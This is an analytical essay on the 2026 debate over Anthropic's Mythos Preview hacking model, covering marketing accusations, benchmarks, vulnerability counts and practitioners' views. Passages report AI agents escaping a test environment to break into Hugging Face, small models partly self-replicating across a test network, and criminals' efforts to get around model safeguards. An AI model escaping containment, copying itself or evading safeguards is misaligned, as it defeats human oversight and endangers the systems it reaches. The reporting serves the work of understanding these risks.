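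Anthropic's April figure of 89% measured how often its contractors agreed with the model about the severity of bugs. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called the figure impressive but incomplete. Other researchers had found that models that catch nearly every real bug may also report plausible flaws in correct code. Schneier and Lie argued that without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were typical or a "highlight reel".

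Davi Ottenheimer's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* made a similar complaint about the system card, the technical document Anthropic published about the model. Seven of its 244 pages cover cybersecurity, and they include neither a count of zero-days nor a false-positive rate. The claim of thousands of flaws appeared only in the announcement and the accompanying blog post.

Anthropic later supplied some of the missing numbers. By its count, the model had reported 23,019 potential flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real, so roughly one in eleven was a false positive. The critics had thought the rate of false positives might be far higher. Ottenheimer objects that the 90.6% covers only the checked reports, about 8% of the total. He is right, and if Anthropic sent the most convincing reports to its checkers first, a smaller share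 of the rest will be real. Still, the figure substantially answers the half of Khlaaf's criticism that concerns false positives, and The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) also includes a favourable account of false positives from a Cisco executive. The figure doesn't address the other half, the lack of any comparison with existing tools.

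Khlaaf's point about access has held up better. At first, the outside companies given access to the model through Project Glasswing had to keep what they learned confidential. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May. When the public version arrived in June, its safeguards hindered independent testers because the filter could not tell them from attackers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, several organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

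Some outsiders could check Anthropic's claims, however. AISI tested Mythos Preview within days of the announcement, and the British government told business leaders that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had tested before. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted alongside Khlaaf on the AI Now Institute's page, thought the claims substantial and did not see the release as theatre. But Anthropic prevented checking by anyone it had not chosen. Schneier and Lie proposed a remedy that would not require a general release: independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers.

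### Who gains power

The argument about power has two versions, which depend on different facts. In Altman's version, Anthropic gains by keeping a tool among its friends, but that works only if the tool is valuable. If Mythos Preview were an ordinary model advertised as dangerous, the companies outside Project Glasswing would have lost nothing, and there would be no power to consolidate. A critic therefore can't consistently claim both that the danger is mostly invented and that Anthropic is hoarding a decisive advantage.

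Sacks's version doesn't have this difficulty, because a false alarm can produce real regulations, and a large company can usually afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a small one. So it is worth asking whether Anthropic used the alarm to get such regulations.

In April it mostly did not. Brad Gerstner, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, pointed out on All-In that Amodei could have announced that AI had crossed a threshold and called for a government moratorium, but had instead organised a group of companies to repair their software. Gerstner had money at stake, but he had suspected Anthropic of regulatory capture before, and Sacks did not dispute his account.

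The events of June also fit the theory poorly. When the government intervened, its export controls kept Anthropic's models from foreign nationals while OpenAI carried on. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why officials had treated the two companies differently. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally aim for rules that restrict its rivals instead. But such a plan could have failed, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether one existed.

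The dispute over open-weight models in July gives Sacks more support. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter defending open models, but Anthropic did not. In a published reply, Amodei said that Anthropic had never called for a ban and described less capable open models as "a public good". But he repeated his call for tighter controls on the ingredients of powerful models, including advanced chips that might reach authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic therefore favours some policies that would hold back its competitors, though Sacks himself had conceded in March that this might not be its reason for favouring them. By August he was again using the phrase "regulatory capture" without much qualification, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported.

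One can worry about the concentration of control without suspecting anyone's motives or doubting Anthropic's announcement. Schneier and Lie thought that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and took its decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness. But they objected that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, when its mistakes would harm people who had no say. Palihapitiya noticed that the announced partners included no airlines or nuclear reactor operators. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the government's measures could also concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies while leaving old, weak systems as they were.

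People who suspect fear-based marketing don't all favor the same policy. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, doubted that the model was as bad as Anthropic said. He endorsed a friend's remark that outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and concluded that governments should oversee what companies release. Sacks had much the same suspicion but wanted less regulation.

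### What a motive proves

An AI company that warns about its models' hacking ability may profit from the warning, but that doesn't make the warning false. The company would warn people if the danger were real and might do so even if it weren't, so the warning is weaker evidence than tests of whether the models can break into systems.

A company's decision to restrict a new model can be weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose someone thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Suppose the company would restrict a dangerous model 90% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time, for publicity or because it is short of computing power. Out of 100 such models, it would restrict 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 30 of the 50 harmless ones. Since 60% of the 75 restricted models are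 dangerous, news of a restriction should raise this person's belief that the model is dangerous from 50% to only 60%.

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. If the company had no commercial reason to restrict a harmless model and did so only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9 and the same news would raise the belief to 90%. Each extra reason for restricting a harmless model brings the ratio closer to 1, at which point the restriction is not evidence either way. The restriction would be evidence against the danger only if companies restricted harmless models more often than dangerous ones, and no critic has suggested that.

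Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the restricted models. Its test detects the dangerous ability in 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 10% of the harmless ones.

| What the person has learned | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The company restricted it | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| The company restricted it and the test found the ability | 36 | 3 | 92% |
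| The company restricted it and the test did not find the ability | 9 | 27 | 25% |

The test is far stronger evidence than the restriction, whether or not it finds the model dangerous, because the laboratory does not earn more for finding danger. A company can also make its own claims more credible by arranging for its lies to be exposed. Anthropic did this when it promised to publish the documents behind its cryptographic fingerprints. If the prospect of exposure cut the share of harmless models that are restricted from 60% to 20%, the restriction alone would justify about 82% confidence that the model is dangerous.

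The critics' statements need the same scrutiny. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and had a reason to call the release marketing whether or not it was, so his claim is weak evidence. In the same month, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) described as a model that OpenAI, too, considered unsafe to release publicly at first. This makes Altman look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about Anthropic. OpenAI may have seen the same danger in its own tests, or noticed how much attention Anthropic was getting.

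Sacks's concession is more informative than Altman's accusation because Sacks had spent months accusing Anthropic of scaring people and could easily have done so again. However, he had not tested the model, and his argument about programming skill would apply to any model that writes good code. That argument is a reason to expect AI models to become better at hacking, but it is weak evidence of how good this one was.

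AISI's evidence should therefore have persuaded people most in April, but it supported a narrower claim than the word "dangerous" suggests. The institute reported that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. No comparable outside result existed for well-defended systems, so anyone who believed the model could break into those was still relying mainly on inference and Anthropic's word.

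## The practitioners' case for a calmer view

Some people who defend networks for a living accepted most of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview but still thought the response was out of proportion. Their case depends on what happens after a model finds a flaw and on how attackers already work, so they had no need to dispute the company's honesty or AISI's tests.

### The view in May

On 20 May, six weeks after the announcement, the Reuters reporter AJ Vicens published interviews with security professionals, some of whom thought the broader response was overblown. By then the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Isaac Evans, who founded the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance", but he saw a large communication gap between practitioners and policymakers. He thought the official response wasn't justified by anything practitioners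 knew about how the model's abilities would carry over to real networks.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official who now works at the security firm Halcyon, said that "our adversaries have gotten really good without AI". Ransomware crews could already complete an attack in under an hour. An intruder with a stolen password does not need a new software flaw. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) reported that Daniel Blackford of the security firm Proofpoint thought ordinary users should worry far more about giving away their passwords. Kaiser's point is good evidence that existing crews have plenty of ways to break in, but weaker evidence about how many crews there will be, because AI could help less skilled people reach the level she describes.

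Anthony Grieco, chief security and trust officer at Cisco, which had access to the model through Project Glasswing, emphasised the skill needed to use it. He compared a new user to someone who has only ever ridden a bike and is handed a Formula One car. To get the most from the model, an organisation needs a lot of computing power and a good harness, the software and instructions within which a model works. Attackers would need these too. But Grieco also praised how quickly the model could scan code.

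Two other people in the same report gave reasons to think the skill barrier would not last. An anonymous researcher with early access said the model could find more with a weaker prompt than its predecessors could. Nick Adam of the financial services company State Street expected people to solve the problems with harnesses and computing power "pretty quickly".

An episode in October supports Adam. The software security executive Dan Lorenc described how his team had rediscovered a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the team's prompt to a frontier model was just "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", though the team had already heard there was something to find and had its own harness. So prompting no longer seems to require much skill, though building a harness still might. But once one person builds a good harness,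 others can copy it.

An attacker who finds a flaw may not be able to use it. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told WashU (2026), the university's news service, that existing defences can make a flaw hard to exploit. Defenders can also examine their own code and databases directly, while an outsider spends time, computing power and money on every barrier. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

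In *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved*, an IBM practitioner agrees that AI mainly speeds up the search for flaws but finds this less comforting, because the search was always the slow, expensive part of an attack. If it takes hours instead of weeks, every later step becomes worth attempting against more targets.

### The bottleneck

The anonymous researcher also argued for calm on the grounds that AI had been turning up "more bugs than we know what to do with" since long before Mythos Preview, and that the hard part was everything that came after finding them.

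Once someone reports a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm that it is real, decide how urgent it is, and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Customers then have to install the repair. The process can go no faster than its slowest step. If a company receives 80 genuine reports a month and its engineers can repair 50 flaws, its backlog grows by 30 a month. If a better model then raises the number of reports to 400, the company still repairs 50, and the backlog grows by 350. Its customers are only a little safer than before, because the engineers can choose the worst 50 flaws from a longer list.

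Attackers also have more flaws available than they use. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted by the Times Leader as *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, cites Google's threat intelligence team's finding that disclosures of new flaws roughly doubled over the first half of 2026, but attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws. If attackers leave almost all flaws unused, a longer list need not lead to more attacks. However, the number of attacks can rise even if the percentage stays low. If monthly disclosures rose from 5,000 to 10,000 and attackers kept exploiting 0.2% of them, the number of exploited flaws would rise from 10 to 20.

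The bottleneck argument is most reassuring when the flaws in the backlog can wait, either because attackers can't find them or because they are very hard to exploit. The argument is much less reassuring once attackers have a similar model. The manufacturer has to get every flaw through every step, while an attacker, who doesn't mind breaking things, needs only one flaw that works.

Suppose a program contains 200 serious flaws, and its maker finds 100 but repairs only 20. Finding the other 80 has not made anyone safer yet, because they still have to be repaired. An attacker who finds ten of the 200 at random can expect nine to work, but only five would work if the maker had repaired all 100.

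Microsoft was worried about this in May. According to Techdirt, a company presentation showed that Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. The model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and a manager said the engineers were in "a mad dash". They were working towards 31 May, the date by which they assumed the rest of the world would have caught up. These engineers saw the backlog as a reason to hurry, although the anonymous researcher had cited it as grounds for calm.

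AI can also speed up some of the slow steps. According to the Bloomberg editorial, a tool that Microsoft tested on Linux took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw, or $36,000 for 10,000 reports. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, told KIOS that the people who maintain the core of Linux were overworked before AI, and that the new model "just makes their lives a lot better". In October, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, for more than 1,400 flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*.

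A large company can therefore check and repair flaws much faster than it could a year ago, although its customers may still take weeks to install the repairs. The bottleneck argument is a good reason to fund repairs as well as discovery, but not to do nothing.

### What criminals told one another

Another reason for calm comes from people who might be expected to benefit from AI hacking. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what users of cybercrime forums wrote about AI. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from such forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

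A program grouped these threads by topic, and two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them. They took 300 from a random sample spread across time and forums, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. The model's selection alone would have been badly misleading, because it was mostly long discussions of AI programming, while the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. Someone who knows about AI crime only from striking news stories is also relying on an unrepresentative sample.

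Forum users had been excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as customised for crime and free of safeguards. They asked for free access and speculated about the future, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools this way. The apparent makers of one such product conceded that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions. Mainstream models saved time for people who could already program, mostly on ordinary software. Beginners were better off with the ready-made scripts that had circulated on the forums for years. AI was more useful for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which criminals had largely automated already.

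Hughes and colleagues attribute this to how cybercrime works as a business. Most criminals reuse other people's tools, and their difficulties are with administration, customers and getting the money out. A model that writes exploits doesn't help much with any of these. The researchers' main advice to governments and industry was "don't panic". They also found that AI models' safeguards worked better than people often assume. After late 2024, users complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues are critical of the AI industry, which makes this finding more credible than it would be from a developer.

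The main sample ends four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't show what criminals would do with a model that good. Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and analysed 575 of them. Criminals had been adopting Claude in large numbers since January, but overwhelmingly for routine programming, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Even July was early, because Anthropic was still withholding hacking ability of that level from the public. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated, criminals could expect to download an equivalent between August and November.

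Anyone can join these forums, so they reveal little about closed gangs or government hackers. Someone with a new method that works also has good reason not to post it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful tool would have led to a trade in copies, guides and technical support, as earlier tools did, and they found no such trade. This is a good reply for tools that thousands of petty criminals could use, but a weaker one for a small, skilled group that makes more money if nobody else has its method.

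Ben Collier presented the findings at a conference in London where Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, gave the pessimistic view. Beaumont described a test in which a model took over a simulated company network from start to finish, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. Both could be right, since Beaumont described what a model could do, and Collier described what criminals had done with the models available to them.

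### What Schneier wrote

Bruce Schneier, whom commentators often count among the sceptics, sounds much more worried in his own post of 13 April than in two accounts of his views. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) led with his complaint about publicity, and Newport quoted only his remark that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws it had found.

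Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and criticised reporters for repeating Anthropic's talking points. But he wrote that the new models could produce effective exploits without human involvement, and that everyone panicking about the consequences was "correct about the problem". He was unsure only about the timing, since the big change might have come six months earlier or might still be six months away.

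Schneier's most reassuring point was that an AI model can find a flaw for someone to fix more easily than it can find the flaw and build an attack, which gives defenders an advantage. He expected that advantage to shrink as better models became public. He also cited the security company Aisle, which reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models. Newport took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was nothing special, but Schneier concluded that the problem was bigger than Mythos Preview, because the cheaper models were already public.

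In an essay published a few days later, Schneier and David Lie thought Mythos Preview was probably least able to find flaws by itself in software unlike the code that models learn from, such as the programs in medical devices, industrial equipment and regional banks. But an attacker who knew one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, and might find flaws that Anthropic's engineers don't know enough to look for.

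Schneier had held similar views for years. In 2021 he predicted that AI able to find new software flaws would be "an incredible boon to hackers everywhere" and would also help defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* (2021). In April 2026 he expected "a mess" in the medium term and an advantage for defenders in the long run, as Hindustan Times' *How AI hackers will shake up cyber-security* reported. Anthropic's researchers expected something similar. He disagreed with the company mostly about its publicity and who should make the decisions.

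### The argument from established controls

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei then warned in an essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. By September, the calmer practitioners were responding to this much bigger claim.

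Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said this was "not a credible warning". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports his objection that Amodei had not explained how the botnet would break into its targets, persist on the internet or escape law enforcement. *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) lists the defences that Martin thought would all have to be absent or fail for this to happen. They include monitoring, networks divided into separate parts, software that blocks suspicious programs on each machine, filtering services that can absorb the floods of traffic botnets send, and joint work by companies and governments to disrupt botnets. These defences can work even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder used, so they offer some protection against zero-days that AI discovers.

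Matt Tait, who once worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that one of Anthropic's best models could copy itself and run outside a data centre, because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers. Matt Hartman, a former US cyber official, thought AI companies could control their agents by monitoring them and limiting their permissions, though this would make the agents slower and less capable.

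Others blamed the July break-in on poor security at OpenAI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the test environment's security "extremely lax" in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, called the incident negligence. He has interests on both sides because his employer sells security products and he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

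These arguments count strongly against the idea that AI could soon take over the whole internet, but less against the idea that it could seriously harm organisations with poor defences. Martin's list describes an organisation with security staff and monitoring, which many smaller ones lack. If OpenAI was negligent with agents it knew to be skilled hackers, a small hospital is unlikely to be more careful. Brenner, who agreed with Martin about the botnet, still considered the July incident serious.

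In October, Anthropic responded to the objection about supercomputers by reporting that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which need far less computing power, could already perform many of the steps of copying themselves to other machines. They had spread across a simplified test network but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Martin detected "vendor exaggeration" in the report, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Tait's point about the most capable models still holds, but it doesn't rule out trouble from smaller ones.

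### Who changed their minds

On 21 October, the PHP Foundation released fixes for two critical flaws, and several European governments took websites offline until they could install the fixes. According to Sundararajan in *Black October*, researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but they managed to make one work only with the help of AI. The difficulty of building the exploit had helped protect those websites for two decades, so the PHP case weakens any argument for calm that relies on exploits being hard to build.

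Sam Altman's change of mind was the most noticeable. In April he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, but the day after the PHP fixes he wrote, "I no longer think we will be able to fix all the bugs." UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) quoted the remark. Altman is not a security practitioner, and his company offers models for finding and fixing such bugs.

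Shane Fry of RunSafe Security said the models' performance over the previous few months had effectively ended any doubt that they would change the industry. A security researcher at Vanderbilt University with two decades of experience wrote in November, in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, that the world's defences had always relied on catastrophic flaws being hard to find. The researcher wrote that this assumption had held "until last month", which puts the turning point in October rather than at the announcement of Mythos Preview.

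Fry was one of seven professionals interviewed for Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. They all agreed that defenders had less time than before, but disagreed about whether a hacking free-for-all would follow. Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode said that more disclosed flaws would not automatically mean more successful attacks. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, argued that AI tended to find exotic bugs that attackers would struggle to use. He had noticed early in the year that AI had become much better at finding real bugs, but this did not persuade him that attackers would benefit as much as people feared.

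Nathan Lambert writes about open-weight models and says he is no cyber expert. A few weeks before the PHP flaws became known, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview for anyone to download in April. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expected that software companies would have to make expensive changes to the way they work, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that.

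## Whether Mythos could do something new

Nathan Lambert's view that an accidental release in April would have done little harm is more plausible if older or smaller models could already do what Mythos Preview did. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models is strong for developing exploits but weaker for finding vulnerabilities, which got most of the publicity.

### One index from fifteen tests

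In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single index. Most measure exploit development. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how much control its exploits achieve on a 16-level scale. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in programs that include the same part of Chrome and the core of Linux. SCONE-Bench uses 405 smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited. Only one of the benchmarks is explicitly about defence.

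Epoch's general method is to estimate the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. An average wouldn't work, because most models had taken only some of the tests and some tests are much harder than others. Suppose model A scored 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. Model B took only the easy test and scored 50%, while model C took only the hard test and scored 40%. B and C have no test in common, but both can be compared with A. C did better than A on the hard test, and A did better than B on the easy one, so C ranks above B. With enough overlaps like these, Epoch can put all the models on one scale.

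Some tasks are impossible, so Epoch also had to estimate the highest possible score on each test. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of takeover it asks for, so Epoch treated 65% as full marks. It found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

Finally, Epoch compared the models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about as good as the trend predicted for a model released seven months later, in November 2026. Epoch thought there was a 90% chance that the true lead was between 3 and 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% range of 1 to 5 months. The overlap between these ranges doesn't show that the models are equal, because part of the uncertainty is probably about the trend line itself, and moving the line would change both leads in the same direction.

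Much of the evidence for Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench and AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so a sceptic could reasonably want more tests from people with no connection to the company. But both benchmarks use real flaws in software that Anthropic did not write, and AISI's networks had no connection to Anthropic.

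### Why the two models first looked equal

In early May, Mythos Preview seemed to have little or no lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of hacking puzzles and almost matched it on a simulated company network. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to catch up, but OpenAI seemed to have done it in a few weeks.

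Epoch AI found two reasons why such comparisons were misleading. First, people were testing two different models under one name. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through development, and a much stronger one that it gave to the Glasswing partners in April. Some published scores came from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The people who reported a tie were therefore correct about that version, but Anthropic was withholding the stronger one.

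The other reason was saturation, which happens when the best models are already near the highest possible score. A mathematics professor and a good school pupil might both get 98% on a multiplication test without being equally good at mathematics. Several of the tests that people first used to compare the models were saturated, including, in Epoch's view, CyberGym. GPT-5.5-Cyber's narrow win over Mythos 5 on CyberGym in June is therefore weak evidence of which was the better hacker.

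The gap became visible on harder tests. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so with one or two. This fits Anthropic's own Firefox experiment, in which the previous Claude model produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch concluded that the improvement in exploit development was large and unambiguous, and critics have produced little evidence against that conclusion.

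### The surge in recorded flaws

The best models had saturated every public test of vulnerability discovery that Epoch could find. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic benchmark in which a model has to find flaws in open-source programs and then exploit them. Mythos Preview achieved at least a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the Firefox experiment.

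Epoch therefore turned to real software and counted CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public records that give each known flaw a standard number. It looked at 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla. Their high- and critical-severity flaws rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. The rise continued over the summer, when Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July, about five times the highest monthly figure from before the announcement.

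Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* objects to this way of counting, in which analysts pick a set of organisations, add up their records and declare that AI has caused a spike. The firm instead examined the top 100 reporting bodies one at a time. It acknowledges that its statistical model fits some of them poorly, such as Oracle, which doesn't publish on a monthly schedule.

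The full records resolve part of this objection. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), all reporting bodies together published an average of about 1,630 serious flaws a month in 2025 and about 8,500 in October 2026, so the increase doesn't depend on the choice of 21. The timing is less clear, because the total for all bodies was higher in March than in April. But these are dates of publication, and Anthropic and its partners had begun using the model before the announcement, so it may have found some of the flaws published in March. By October, many other capable models were available, so nobody could credit the whole rise to Mythos Preview.

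The Glasswing partners' own counts are even larger. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with the model, and that several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The company had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. People had checked 1,752 of the reports from that scan and confirmed 62.4% as real flaws of high or critical severity. If the unchecked reports hold up at the same rate, the scan found nearly 3,900 such flaws.

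That number is impressive, but the model had rated all 1,752 of these flaws as serious, and it was wrong about more than a third of them. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. The early sample seems to have made the model look more accurate than it was, as people suspected at the time.

### Separating the model from the money

None of these counts shows that older models would have missed the same flaws. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, OpenAI was funding searches through its own programme, and the publicity led many more people to look for flaws. Epoch AI thought the surge could have come largely from the extra spending.

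Suppose a company spent $10,000 on a search with an older model last year and confirmed 20 flaws. This year it spends $100,000 with a new model and confirms 120. To know why the number rose, the company needs to know how many flaws the older model would have found for $100,000. Most of the increase came from the extra money if the older model would have found 100, but from the new model if it would have found only 25.

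A fair comparison would therefore give both models the same budget and the same harness. Each model would need its own untouched copy of the code, because if the first model's findings have been repaired, the second can find only what the first missed. The people checking the reports shouldn't know which model wrote them. They should also record how long the checking takes, because a model that finds no more flaws but wastes half as much of the engineers' time would still be an improvement.

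Nobody has published a test quite like this for Mythos Preview. The closest is *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which had seven other models look for unknown flaws in 12 parts of the core of Windows. Every search had the same budget. The best model, one of OpenAI's Sol series, found 116 separate bugs, and Claude Opus 5 found 56. Three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. The budgets weren't equal in dollars, so a cheap model could have made more attempts for the same price. Even so, the best model found at least six times as many bugs as any of the open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any decent model will do if someone pays for enough searching.

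Project Glasswing also created a rough natural experiment. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the partner companies had Mythos Preview, while the outside researchers who report flaws to them could use only public models. If the number of flaws found by a company's own staff rose much faster than the number found by outsiders in the same products, this would suggest that access to Mythos Preview helped. The comparison still could not separate the model's effect from that of the free usage the partners received at the same time.

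### What Aisle's small models were shown

The best-known evidence that Mythos Preview had found nothing special came from the security company Aisle within days of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small, cheap models only the relevant code from flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest had 3.6 billion parameters active at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

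The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models explained it fully and another explained part of it. A third classified the code as robust, although it had done very well on FreeBSD. Fort used "jagged" to describe how a model can excel at one security task and fail at another.

The obvious objection is that Aisle had already done the search, since it showed the models the flawed section of code and asked what was wrong with it. Some prompts also contained a hint, such as a suggestion to consider the arithmetic overflow behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledged both points, but replied that a well-designed system would divide a program into small pieces anyway, so each model would eventually receive the piece with the flaw.

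That reply works only if the model doesn't report flaws in the other pieces. Two days after the announcement, in response to a reader, Fort tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. They wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 attempts, and only one model was right every time. In a program with 5,000 functions, five of them seriously flawed, a model that detected all five but also flagged about two thirds of the sound functions would produce five useful reports and more than 3,300 useless ones. Fort considered this a reason to build a good checking system around the model, which is what Aisle sells.

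Two other companies tried giving older models more code. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security firm Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. None identified either the OpenBSD or the FreeBSD flaw. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security instead gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a review process that worked through the code in chunks. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 then found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none. Whether Opus 4.6 found that flaw therefore depended on how people organised its work.

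Later, *Antiproof* (2026) combined a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex, a public model released two months before the Mythos announcement. It found the OpenBSD flaw again for 46 cents and the FreeBSD flaw for $1.73. *Code-Augur* (2026) used an open-weight model to find, for $1.39, a flaw that Mythos Preview had reported in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library.

These prices are far below the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, but that sum paid for a thousand runs and dozens of other findings. A successful search is also easier to design once someone has shown that there is something to find. *Antiproof* also found new flaws, which is better evidence. It scanned 50 popular open-source projects, collected 17,574 suspected flaws, and accepted 510 as demonstrably exploitable. Twelve had received CVE numbers by the time the paper was published.

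So Aisle was largely right that, with good engineering, cheaper models can find many vulnerabilities, though its first experiment didn't prove it. Aisle offered much less evidence about exploits. Fort asked the models how they would get around an obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, and none proposed the solution Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested other approaches, which he didn't test. He thought that exploit development might depend on having a frontier model, but that defenders needed it less often.

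### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl, which he describes in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), became the sceptics' favourite example. Anthropic had offered him access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it, so someone else ran a scan and sent him the results on 6 May. The scan report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity.

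Epoch counted the other four as false positives. Stenberg counted only three, which flagged behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and called the fourth an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives among them.

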